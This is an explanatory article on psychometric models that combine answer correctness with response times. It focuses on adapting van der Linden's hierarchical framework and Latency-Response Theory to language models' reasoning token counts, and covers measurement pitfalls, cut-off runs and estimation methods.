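# Response times, token counts and reasoning traces in psychometric models of AI performance

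## Item response models and response times

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate a test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. Psychometricians developed it for human exams from the 1950s on. Researchers now fit the same models to the answers of language models, and some have begun to add data on how long the language model took, how much text it wrote before answering, and what that text contains.

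Suppose two language models answer the same 14 of 30 competition mathematics questions correctly, but one writes a few hundred words of working before each answer and the other writes several thousand. Their scores can't show whether the difference in length reflects ability or only wordiness. Someone could argue that the longer writer is abler because it works things through, or that the shorter one is because it gets the same result with less. Using the lengths as evidence of ability requires a statistical model of how the two are related. Psychometricians had built such models for human response times well before there were language models to test.

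### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT calls each question an item. It represents the test taker's ability by an unobserved number θ, on a scale where zero is usually the population average and one unit is one standard deviation. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ, and a test taker whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around b. Plotting the chance against θ gives an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for weak test takers to near 1 for strong ones.

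For an item with b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, a test taker with θ = 1 has a(θ − b) = 0.75, so the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−0.75), or about 0.68. At θ = 0 the chance is 0.32. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the same two test takers would have chances of 0.56 and 0.44, so a right answer would do little to distinguish them. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice tests and much less for questions that ask for a number.

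To fit the model, a statistician uses a table with one row per test taker and one column per item to find the abilities and item parameters that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The two language models above have identical rows, so they get identical ability estimates. If they had solved different sets of 14 items, their estimates would differ only if the discriminations of the solved items had different sums. Solving 14 hard items therefore gives the same estimate as solving 14 easy ones of equal discrimination, provided both language models attempted all 30 items.

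Benchmarks, the standard sets of items on which developers compare language models, usually report only the share of correct answers. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for IRT instead. A raw score treats every item as equally informative, whereas IRT estimates what each item contributes. In the two-parameter model, an item's statistical information about θ is a²P(1 − P). For the item with a = 1.5, this is 0.56 when ability matches difficulty and about 0.02 when ability is three units higher, so a question that almost every current model solves is of almost no use for ranking them. Benchmark builders can drop such questions, and they can also run an adaptive test, which picks each item according to the ability estimate so far. Using fewer items matters because a full evaluation can take thousands of hours of processor time per model.

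### From seconds to speed

Unlike a paper exam, a computerized exam can log response time, the seconds a person spends on each item, as well as answers. Response time alone does not measure speed, because some items take more work than others. In an example from van der Linden's *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), one examinee adds two three-digit numbers in 9 seconds, and another adds two three-digit and two two-digit numbers in 13 seconds. The second examinee took longer but may well have worked faster, since the sum was longer.

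Speed in this sense is labor divided by time, so time is labor divided by speed. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and a random term covers the variation from one occasion to the next:

$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_j - \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0, \alpha_j^{-2})$$

Here T is the time of person i on item j, τ is the person's latent speed, and β is the item's time intensity, the amount of work it requires. The parameter α is larger for items whose times vary less. If β = 4, a person of average speed (τ = 0) has a median time of e⁴, about 55 seconds, and a person with τ = 0.5 has a median of about 33 seconds. The model is lognormal because the logarithm of time follows a normal distribution. Its long right tail suits response times, which cannot be negative but can be very long. Van der Linden checked the model on operational tests and found a satisfactory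 fit, with slightly too few very short times on some items. However, Jin, Yun and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Latent Space Accumulator Model for Response Time* that real times often violate the assumed distribution, which biases the estimates.

Van der Linden had already built the time equation into a two-level model, set out in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2005) and published in *Psychometrika* in 2007. The lower level describes one person's response to one item, using an IRT model with θ for correctness and the lognormal model with τ for time. The two models share no parameters. The upper level gives θ and τ a bivariate normal distribution across the population of test takers, with correlation ρ. A similar distribution across items lets difficulty correlate with time intensity.

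The lower level assumes conditional independence, meaning that once θ and τ are known, whether a person got an item right and how long they took on it carry no further information about each other. The same act of solving produces both, but the argument is that nothing else links them if θ and τ capture everything about the person that affects correctness and time. The assumption also requires the person to work at a roughly constant speed throughout the test. In data from the American accountancy exam, van der Linden and his co-workers found statistically significant but tiny violations, averaging about half a second on items that took close to a minute. Violations may be larger in other tests, and *Improving precision of ability estimation* proposes a check for cases where the remaining variation in time still carries information about ability.

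The two halves of the model share no parameters, so response times inform the estimate of ability only through ρ, the correlation between ability θ and speed τ. Suppose both traits have mean 0 and variance 1. Before seeing any data, the best guess for a person's θ is 0. Once the person's speed is known from the times, the best guess becomes ρτ, and the variance around it shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ². With ρ = −0.65, a person one standard deviation slower than average has an expected ability of +0.65 and a remaining variance of 0.58. With ρ = 0.04, the variance hardly changes. The answers then refine this estimate in the usual way. Even a perfect measurement of speed leaves the variance at 1 − ρ², which limits how much the times can help. *A Note on the Hierarchical Model for Responses and Response Times* (Ranger, 2013) proves that their contribution to the information in a test is bounded.

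When reasoning length takes the place of response time, the two language models with 14 right answers can get different ability estimates. The one that writes more gets the higher estimate if more able models in the population tend to write more, and the lower estimate if they tend to write less. Whether length raises or lowers the estimate depends entirely on the other models in the data, so a model that writes at length for reasons unrelated to ability is still scored higher or lower for it.

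### The trade-off within a person and the correlation across people

Most people make more mistakes when they hurry. This speed–accuracy trade-off describes how one person's accuracy changes with their pace, whereas the correlation ρ compares different people, each working at the pace they chose. The two relationships can have opposite signs. Suppose Ana answers 80% of items correctly at leisure and 70% in a hurry, while Ben answers 60% correctly at leisure and 50% in a hurry. If Ana hurries and Ben doesn't, the faster student scores 70% and the slower one 60%. Speed and accuracy are then positively related across the two students, even though hurrying lowers each student's accuracy.

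For this reason van der Linden insists that only an experiment can demonstrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy, by making the same person speed up or slow down and measuring how their success rate changes. Plotting different people's speeds against their abilities does not demonstrate it. It also follows that the θ a test estimates is the ability a person shows at the pace they chose, and that scores rank people by ability only if they all work at the same speed.

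The correlations vary considerably across tests. A positive correlation in the first column of numbers means that more able people worked faster, and a positive one in the second means that harder items took more time.

| Test (estimates that van der Linden collected) | Speed and ability | Difficulty and time intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed forces aptitude battery | .04 | .65 |
| Uniform CPA Exam (accountancy) | .30 | .30 |
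| Graduate Management Admission Test, quantitative | −.25 | −.33 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | .25 | .51 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −.65 | – |

Van der Linden attributes the spread in the speed–ability column to time management: able test takers know to speed up under a tight limit and to slow down when they have time to spare, so that they make the most of it. This is plausible, but the correlations alone cannot confirm it. Whatever the cause, researchers cannot apply a value of ρ from one test to another, let alone from people to machines.

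The arithmetic test also shows that an analyst who uses raw times without item parameters can wrongly conclude that abler people work more slowly. Speed and ability were practically unrelated, but abler people spent substantially more time on the test. Van der Linden explains that the test was adaptive, so abler people received harder items, which took longer.

### What testers do with response times

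One use of response times is to estimate ability more precisely from the same number of items. *Modeling Item Responses with Response Times as Collateral Information*, a 2025 chapter on large-scale educational assessments, illustrates the gain in reliability with the 2015 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

The other main use of response times is to detect rapid guessing, where a person answers too quickly to have read and thought about the question. Such answers are correct about as often as random guesses would be, which violates the IRT model's assumption that the probability of success depends on θ. A bored student's ability is then underestimated. Wise (2017), in *Rapid-guessing behavior*, treats very short times as a sign of disengagement whether or not the test has consequences for the person. The usual method is to set a time threshold, for the whole test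 or for each item, and flag every faster answer.

The OECD's *How much effort did students invest in the PISA test?*, an annex to the 2018 results, treats a response in under five seconds to a mathematics or science item as a sign of low effort. In Qatar, 8.5% of responses were that fast, while most countries had very few. But Denmark had one of the largest shares of students who never responded that quickly, and also one of the largest shares who said they would have tried harder if the test had counted towards their marks. These students may have misreported their effort. The OECD acknowledges that some may also have lost focus and guessed only after a long time. A long response time is therefore poor evidence that a student tried, even though a short one is fair evidence that the student did not.

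### Tokens and reasoning traces

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are typically a word or a piece of a word. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer, and the reasoning length is the number of tokens in it. Latency is the number of seconds between sending a prompt and receiving the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that lets the user request less or more reasoning.

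Xu and colleagues' Latency-Response Theory (LaRT) adapts van der Linden's framework by treating reasoning length as the counterpart of response time. The parallel has merit. A model produces tokens one at a time, and each takes a further step of computation, so a longer trace means more computation before the answer. The length depends on both the item and the model. Unless the user imposes a cap, the model's own output determines where the trace stops, much as an examinee with time to spare decides when to move on.

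The parallel between response times and token counts is limited in several ways. A token takes different amounts of computation in different models, whereas a second is the same for every test-taker. The models that Xu and colleagues tested range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the largest needs far more arithmetic per token than the smallest. The logic of rapid guessing also does not carry over unchanged. A five-second answer from a person is suspicious because people need time to read, but a language model processes the whole question before it writes its first token, so a very short trace does not show that it skipped the question.

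Repeated testing is easier with language models than with people. People remember items they have seen, so testers normally have only one answer and one response time per person and item. A researcher can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, without the model remembering earlier attempts, and see how correctness and response length vary together on that item. The researcher can also vary the model's effort setting to study the speed–accuracy trade-off experimentally, with the same model and the same items.

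Unlike a response time, a trace has content that reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether it is valid to score the steps as well as count the tokens depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from length and correctness, and experiments give reason to doubt it in some cases. A written step may have played no part in producing the answer, whereas an examinee's response time does measure time that passed before the answer.

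## Whether to record seconds, tokens or text

To apply a joint model to a language model, a researcher needs a number to replace a person's response time. It could be the latency in seconds, the count of all tokens produced, the count of tokens before the final answer, or the smallest token count among several correct attempts. The researcher can also keep the text itself. Researchers have to decide what to record before collecting data, because some omissions can't be repaired later. For example, a run that hit its token limit looks much like one that finished, unless someone recorded why it stopped.

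### Latency in seconds

Latency is the most literal counterpart of response time, and it is what matters to a user waiting for an answer. But much of it depends on the equipment. If a model produces n tokens at s tokens per second, then

$$\text{latency} = w + \frac{n}{s}$$

where w covers the network, the queue for the server and the reading of the prompt. Only n reflects how the model dealt with the question. A faster chip raises s and shortens the latency without changing a word of the output. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a comparison of people and reasoning models in which Andrea de Varda timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem.

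If s were constant for each model, it would do little harm, because when w is small, taking logarithms turns s into a fixed shift that a joint model would absorb into that model's latent speed τ. In practice s changes from one request to the next, because servers process many users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which an eleventh request joins a batch of ten. The server normally then produces 931 tokens per second in total, but only about 415 if the new request requires exactly reproducible output, which forces the whole batch onto slower code. If the requests share this throughput equally, a 5,000-token trace takes 59 seconds normally and 133 seconds on the slower code. A researcher who sent one of the other ten requests could not tell why it was slow.

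The time to the first visible token is an even worse measure, because developers can shorten it without making the question easier. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, notes that if they choose not to receive reasoning text, the server skips sending it and the answer starts to appear sooner. OpenAI advises developers who want a quick first token to ask the model for a short preamble before it reasons further.

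Seconds are the right measure when the research question is about waiting time, such as whether a model can answer before a deadline. They are also usable when the researcher controls the machine, keeps the hardware fixed and runs one request at a time, but in that case they add little information beyond a token count.

### Which tokens to count

A token count stays the same on a faster chip, and it behaves at least partly like a response time. De Varda found that a reasoning model wrote more tokens for problems that took people longer. The researcher still has to decide which tokens to count.

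Total output tokens include the final answer and any explanation and formatting. That hardly matters when the answer is a single number, but when the task is to write a program, the program may be longer than the reasoning. Reasoning length excludes the answer, so it is closer to what a joint model is meant to capture, but measuring it requires a boundary between the reasoning and the answer, which some models' outputs lack. Benjamin Marie, who evaluates models for his newsletter The Kaitchup, found that Qwen3 Instruct, a model without a separate trace, writes thousands of tokens of self-questioning and partial attempts into its answers to competition mathematics questions, so its reasoning length would be recorded as zero. To compare such a model with a reasoning model, a researcher should use total output for both, or find where the final answer begins in each text.

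Xu and colleagues define length as a positive whole number because their model takes its logarithm, so it can't handle a response with zero reasoning tokens. Anthropic notes that current Claude models may skip reasoning on a simple request. The zeros will therefore fall mostly on the easiest items, and dropping them would distort the estimates for those items. Counting total output instead of reasoning alone avoids this problem.

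Some reported zeros are also false. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a user of Google's developer forum shows a response that contains a line of reasoning text but has a reasoning token count of 0. Another post there, *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, reports that the count is missing at the low effort setting but present at medium and high. A script that converted the missing count to zero would record that the model had not reasoned. These are individual users' reports, and Google may have fixed both faults since, but they show why a researcher should check a few responses by hand.

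Even an accurate token count partly measures writing style. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study by the AI laboratory Nous Research, gave several models a competition problem about apples on six trees. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and gpt-oss-120b used 268. Both reached the right answer, 220, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 probably did not do nearly twelve times as much useful work to get there. The models with shorter traces wrote in clipped phrases with little formatting, and they rechecked their answer far fewer times.

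### Tokenizers

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Nous Research found between 3 and 3.4 characters per token for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On the same 34,000-character trace, a tokenizer averaging 3.0 characters per token would produce 11,333 tokens, and one averaging 3.4 would produce 10,000. In the lognormal model, a constant 13% surplus lowers a model's τ by ln(3.4/3.0), or 0.125, which can be enough to change the order of models that are close together. The surplus may also vary with the material, since tokenizers can treat digits, code and ordinary prose differently.

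OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports counts from each model's own tokenizer, so the unit still differs between models when all the data come from this one service. Running every trace through one common tokenizer, or counting characters, fixes this. A study of computing effort should still use the model's own count, because those tokens correspond to the steps of computation it took to write the trace. A common tokenizer measures how much text the model wrote, and a study of how much working a model shows should use that count.

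Researchers can recount tokens only if they have the original text. If a provider returns only a count, they must also accept the provider's rounding. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer testing GPT-5 reported seeing reasoning counts only in steps of 64. Steps of that size matter little for a trace of 10,000 tokens, but they matter for one of 100.

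### What providers disclose

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning trace. Their APIs return at most a summary of it, along with a billed token count that reflects the full trace's length.

| Provider | Reasoning text returned | Count of reasoning tokens | Control over effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary on request | Separate field; also part of billed output | Up to seven levels, from none to max, depending on the model; separate standard and pro modes |
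| Anthropic | Summary or nothing; nothing is the default on newer models | Full length included in billed output | Effort levels up to max, as soft guidance |
| Google | Summary on request | Separate field | Up to four levels, from minimal to high; a token budget on Gemini 2.5 models |

The length of a reasoning summary is not a valid measure of reasoning length. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries and warns that the billed token count does not match the visible text. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because Anthropic notes that several of its newer models may refuse to do so.

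Nous Research checked for summarized reasoning by plotting the visible characters in each response against the tokens billed for it. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for complete text. Gemini models returned about one, and most OpenAI and Claude models about 0.3, so most of their text was missing. The separate reasoning counts were also unreliable. Some covered only the summary, and others were larger than the count for the whole response. Nous Research therefore used total completion tokens as its main measure, which is still the safest choice for comparing closed models from different companies. Its findings about particular interfaces date from 2025, so anyone relying on a separate reasoning count today would need to repeat the check.

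Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because the reasoning text is available but the software that runs the model may not report how many tokens it contains. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that operate a computer, leaves open-weight models out of its analysis of reasoning tokens for this reason. Researchers who save the raw text can count the tokens afterwards with the model's own tokenizer.

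### Runs cut off at the token limit

A token limit is the largest number of tokens that a model may produce in one run. A model that reaches the limit stops even if it has not finished. OpenAI marks such a response "incomplete" and warns that it can end before any visible answer. If the limit was 10,000 tokens, the recorded length is a censored observation, meaning that the researcher knows only that the finished trace would have been longer than that.

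Suppose two models each attempt an item five times, and every run that reaches 10,000 tokens stops there:

| | Lengths of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, no limit | 4,000; 6,000; 8,000; 14,000; 28,000 | 12,000 |
| Model A, limit of 10,000 | 4,000; 6,000; 8,000; 10,000; 10,000 | 7,600 |
| Model B, with or without the limit | 7,000; 7,500; 8,000; 8,500; 9,000 | 8,000 |

A's true mean is 1.5 times B's, but treating the cut-off runs as complete makes A's mean lower than B's. Deleting the two cut-off runs lowers A's mean further, to 6,000. Averaging logarithms, which amounts to using the geometric mean, does not help either. With the cut-off runs treated as complete, A's geometric mean falls from about 9,450 to 7,190, below B's 7,970. The median stays at 8,000, as it will whenever fewer than half of the runs hit the limit, but it is the same for both models and does not reflect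 A's long runs.

Published averages have this problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports the mean number of tokens models generated on arithmetic problems, with a cap of 10,240 per attempt. The highest mean is 10,240, so every attempt included in it must have reached the cap. Multiplication in base 7 averaged 7,391 tokens and addition in base 10 averaged 2,702, a ratio of 2.7. The cap presumably cut off more of the multiplication attempts, in which case the ratio would be larger without it.

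A joint model can use censored runs without pretending that they finished. For a completed run, the likelihood contains the probability density of the observed length. For a run cut off at limit c, it contains the probability of any length above c:

$$P(T > c) = 1 - \Phi\big(\alpha(\ln c - \beta + \tau)\big)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and α, β and τ mean the same as in van der Linden's time equation. With β = 9, τ = 0 and α = 1.5, the median length is about 8,100 tokens, and under the model 38% of runs would exceed 10,000. The correction assumes that the unobserved lengths beyond the limit follow the lognormal shape, so it becomes unreliable when a large share of runs hit the limit.

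The limit also affects correctness, because a run that stops before giving an answer counts as wrong even if a higher limit might have let it reach the right one. This is part of the reason that long runs are more often wrong. Other limits can have the same effect. In *CLASHarness*, each agent had 20 steps per round, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort used all 20 in 91.9% of its failed rounds.

Researchers can avoid cut-off runs by choosing items that models can finish. Nous Research left out the harder competition problems because some models would have needed more than 30,000 tokens for them. Cut-off runs therefore distort its averages less, but the averages cover only the easier problems. A high token limit is better if the budget allows it. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting, and researchers can raise the limit for any item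 on which runs still get cut off.

Researchers should distinguish hard limits from controls that only steer the model. Anthropic strictly enforces its maximum token setting but describes its effort setting as guidance. According to Google's guide, a model may use more or fewer tokens than its token budget, despite the name.

### One run is a noisy measurement

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question can differ in length. In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reports that a Gemini model at the low setting used 63,853 reasoning tokens on a 42-token prompt and returned no answer. Over two days, 36 of the developer's calls used between 60,000 and 65,000 tokens. One run of that length in a set of five would dominate the mean token count.

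Temperature is the setting that controls this randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Runs can still differ, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may change this order when the batch size changes, so the output for one request can depend on which other requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this divergence across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that moving from two chips to four generally increased it. Server load can therefore affect token counts too, though much less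 directly than it affects seconds.

How many repeats a study needs depends on what it estimates. If the logarithm of length varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single run will usually fall between 0.38 and 2.7 times the typical length for that model and item. Averaging ten runs on the log scale narrows this range to between 0.73 and 1.36 times. Estimating a model's overall speed τ requires fewer runs per item because run-to-run noise averages out across items, so 30 items with one run each may be enough. But one run per item isn't enough to tell whether a model's traces for a particular question are consistently longer than expected or whether only that one was.

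### The shortest correct attempt

A researcher can record the smallest token count among a model's correct attempts at an item, rather than averaging the repeats. This estimates the least reasoning the model needs to solve the item. It leaves out padding and runs that got stuck in a loop, and it keeps failures from inflating the measure. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the median failed attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one, so an average over all attempts would partly reflect how often the model failed.

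However, the minimum has serious faults as a statistic. It rests on a single run, and it falls as the number of runs grows. If a model's typical length is 5,000 tokens, with the same standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the shortest of 5 correct attempts will typically be about 2,800 tokens, and the shortest of 50 about 1,600. With five attempts, the minimum is also about 50% noisier than the average on the log scale.

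Using the shortest correct trace is a particular problem for a joint model of correctness and length, because more capable models have more correct attempts to choose from. If two models write traces of the same typical length, but one solves an item in all 50 attempts and the other in only 5, the first model's shortest correct trace will be little more than half as long as the second's. The length measure would then partly reflect correctness because of the statistic the researcher chose. Comparing the same number of correct attempts for each model removes this effect. A low percentile, such as the tenth, is less sensitive to the number of attempts, though it is still noisy when there are few.

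On multiple-choice items, a short trace followed by a guess will sometimes be correct, which makes the minimum too low. If a model never solves an item, there is no minimum, so the data are missing for the hardest items and the weakest models. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) takes a related approach within a single trace, looking for the shortest opening portion that is enough for a correct answer.

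The shortest correct attempt is a reasonable measure for studying how much reasoning an item requires, provided that the model solves the item often and the study makes many attempts. It is the wrong measure for estimating a model's habitual speed, because it leaves out the model's typical attempts.

### Keeping the text

A researcher who has the raw trace should save it even if the analysis will use only its length, because recounting tokens later with another tokenizer or a different boundary between reasoning and answer requires the text. The text also contains information that its length does not. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found practically no correlation between token count and a measure of how efficiently each trace's reasoning flowed (r = −0.05).

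Text has to be scored before it can be used as a variable, and scoring introduces errors in addition to any doubts about whether the text faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. Text is worth scoring when the research question concerns the steps themselves, such as where a solution goes wrong. Closed models provide only a summary to score, so any result depends partly on the model that wrote the summary.

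### What to log for each run

- The exact model version, the provider that served it and the date.
- The effort setting and any reasoning mode, including defaults. Google's default is medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash and high for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The labels do not mean the same amount of reasoning everywhere: in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial at its max setting, and GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh. If the effort changes during a conversation, OpenAI's responses go on reporting the original setting, so the log must include the change.
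- The temperature, or a note that the provider fixed it. Anthropic's newer models reject any value other than the default.
- The token limit, plus any limit on steps or tool calls.
- The tokenizer behind each count, and whether the count covers the reasoning alone or the whole output. OpenAI's pro mode adds up all the work behind an answer, so its count may not be the length of a single trace.
- The stop reason. Anthropic uses different codes for reaching the token limit and for filling the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. The developer who tested GPT-5 found the field for the reason empty even on cut-off runs, so it is worth comparing each count with the limit as well.
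- The number of repeats per item, with the length and correctness of every run rather than their averages.

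## Fitting correctness and reasoning length in one model

Latency-Response Theory (LaRT) starts from IRT's table of right and wrong answers and adds a second table, with the same rows and columns, for the reasoning lengths. Xu and colleagues explain both with three equations:

$$P(R_{ij}=1)=\Phi(a_j\theta_i+b_j)$$

$$\ln T_{ij}\sim N(\omega_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j)$$

$$(\theta_i,\tau_i)\sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

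R equals 1 when test taker i answers item j correctly, T is the reasoning length in tokens, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The test taker's ability. Zero is the average of the test takers in the data, and one unit is a standard deviation. |
| τ | The test taker's latent speed, on the same kind of scale. A lower value means longer traces. |
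| a | The item's discrimination. |
| b | The item's easiness. An average test taker has a chance Φ(b) of answering correctly, so a smaller b means a harder item. |
| ω | The average log length on the item for a test taker of average speed. |
| φ | How strongly lengths on the item respond to differences in speed. |
| λ | The variance in log length that speed does not explain. |
| ρ | The correlation between ability and speed across test takers. |

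The usual IRT difficulty is −b/a, the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. An item with a = 0.8 and b = −0.4 has a difficulty of 0.5, and so does one with a = 1.6 and b = −0.8. An average test taker has a 34% chance of answering the first item correctly and a 21% chance on the second, because the second item's curve is steeper and falls further below 50% over the same distance in ability.

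Suppose the item with a = 0.8 and b = −0.4 also has ω = 7.5 and φ = 0.6:

| Test taker | Chance of a correct answer | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, τ = 0 | Φ(−0.4) = 34% | e^7.5, about 1,800 tokens |
| θ = 1, τ = −1 | Φ(0.4) = 66% | e^8.1, about 3,300 tokens |

LaRT takes its overall design from van der Linden, whose framework also used Φ for correctness, in a version that allows for guessing. Φ gives nearly the same curve as the logistic function in the two-parameter model, but on a different scale, so a discrimination of 0.8 in LaRT corresponds to about 1.4 in that model. LaRT adds φ to van der Linden's time equation, so a change in speed no longer has the same effect on every item. One unit of τ multiplies the length by e^φ, which is 1.8 when φ = 0.6 and 3.3 when φ = 1.2. An item that every model fails can still affect the ability estimates, because its reasoning lengths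 are evidence about τ, which is correlated with θ.

LaRT also keeps the conditional independence assumption. With ρ = −0.8 and λ = 0.25, the item above has a correlation of about 0.38 between log length and the underlying propensity to answer correctly. The correlation is the same if the length comes from one item and the answer from another with the same parameters, so LaRT cannot represent an extra link between a trace and the answer that follows it.

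### Why the likelihood has no closed form

Fitting LaRT means finding the item parameters and the ρ that make the two tables most probable. Nobody observes θ or τ, so the probability of one test taker's data is an average over all the values they could have:

$$P(R_i,T_i)=\iint p(\theta,\tau)\prod_{j}P(R_{ij}\mid\theta)\,P(T_{ij}\mid\tau)\;d\theta\,d\tau$$

The integral over τ can be solved exactly because it involves only normal densities. The integral over θ contains a product of Φ terms, one for each of up to 500 items, and has no elementary formula.

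Direct maximization is feasible for the model as it stands, although Xu and colleagues call it infeasible because the integral has so many dimensions. Test takers are independent, so each has a separate integral, and once τ is removed, that integral runs over a single variable. A computer can approximate it by quadrature, a weighted sum over a grid of points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses this approach for a related IRT model. Quadrature can fail on long tests, however, because after 500 items the plausible values of θ for one test taker fall in such a narrow range that a coarse grid may miss it. Sampling avoids this problem and extends more easily to models with several abilities.

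A simpler option is to treat every θ as one more parameter and estimate all the parameters together. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fits its IRT models this way, with normal priors to keep the estimates stable. But errors in the ability estimates carry over into the item parameters, which matters most when each test taker answers few items.

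### Estimating the item parameters and the correlation

Expectation–maximization (EM) is a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. It alternates between inferring the likely values of θ and τ from the data and current parameters, and updating the parameters based on that inference. LaRT uses a version called stochastic approximation EM, which replaces the difficult expectation with random draws.

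1. **Starting values.** The algorithm finds the single pattern across test takers that accounts for most of the variation in the right and wrong answers, and does the same for the log lengths. These patterns give rough values of θ, τ, a and φ, item averages give b and ω, and the correlation between the rough θ and τ values gives ρ.
2. **Sampling.** For each test taker, the algorithm draws one plausible θ given the answers, the lengths and the current parameters, then one plausible τ given that θ and the lengths.
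3. **Averaging.** The draws turn the intractable likelihood into an ordinary function of the parameters. The algorithm blends this function into a running average with weight 1/t at iteration t. The tenth set of draws gets a weight of 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01, so the noise from any one set fades.
4. **Maximization.** A hill-climbing routine finds the parameters that maximize the running average. The algorithm then returns to the sampling step and stops when the parameters settle.

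The sampling step is fast because the model uses Φ for correctness and a lognormal for length. For example, suppose a test has 30 items, all with φ = 0.6 and λ = 0.25, and ρ = −0.8. If a test taker's traces are consistently 1.8 times the typical length, the lengths alone imply a normal distribution for θ with mean 0.78 and variance 0.37. Multiplying this by the Φ terms for the right and wrong answers gives a skewed curve from a known family, the unified skew-normal. The algorithm can draw from it exactly, so it doesn't need a long chain of approximate samples.

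Starting values affect how accurate the estimates are. The conventional procedure starts from a cruder guess and gives full weight to the newest draws for some iterations, to move quickly towards the right region. Xu and colleagues tried this with 20 such iterations on 200 simulated datasets, and some estimates of a and b were very far from the true values. Their own starting values gave smaller errors for every parameter.

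Two of the published equations for LaRT contain errors that would affect anyone programming the model from them. The printed log-likelihood subtracts N ln λ for each item, where N is the number of test takers, but a normal distribution with variance λ requires half of that. Maximizing the printed version gives half the correct λ and makes the lengths look twice as informative about speed. The supplement's formula for the variance of θ given the lengths also lacks a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²) in its second term. If the lengths carried no information, this variance should be 1, but at ρ = −0.8 the printed formula gives 0.47. The errors may be only in the paper and not in the code. In the simulations, the estimation errors in λ and ρ shrank as the number of test takers rose from 100 to 500, which is some evidence that the code is right.

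### Estimating each test taker's ability and speed

Once the item parameters and ρ have converged, Xu and colleagues hold them fixed and find the most probable pair of θ and τ for each test taker. This maximum a posteriori estimate combines the test taker's data with the population distribution. The search is quick because the posterior has two dimensions and a single peak, and they can estimate θ and τ for a new model later without a refit.

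Suppose two test takers each solve 14 of 30 items, all with the parameters from the example above. Using the answers alone, both have an estimated θ of 0.37. With the lengths included and ρ = −0.8, the estimates become:

| Reasoning lengths | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times the typical length | 0.46 |
| Typical | 0.32 |

The ability estimate for the test taker with typical lengths drops below 0.37 because average speed makes average ability more likely, and the lengths pull the estimate more strongly towards that average. The gap between the two estimates is 0.14, about half the standard error of 0.26. This standard error is somewhat too small because it treats the item parameters as known, when they are estimates from fewer than 150 test takers.

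### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameters imply the same distribution of data. Without this property, two researchers could fit the same data equally well and report different discriminations, and more data would not settle which set is right. Xu and colleagues prove that LaRT is identifiable if at least three items have a nonzero a, at least three have a nonzero φ, and the sum of each of these parameters across items is positive.

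The reason for requiring three items is easiest to see in the lengths. Under LaRT, the covariance between the log lengths on two items is the product of their φ values. If a test has only two items and the covariance is 0.36, both could have φ = 0.6, or one could have 0.9 and the other 0.4, and the lengths alone cannot tell these apart. The variance of each item's log length does not help because it equals φ² + λ, and a larger λ can make up for a smaller φ. With three items there are three products, which determine all three values up to sign:

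$$\varphi_1^2=\frac{(\varphi_1\varphi_2)(\varphi_1\varphi_3)}{\varphi_2\varphi_3}$$

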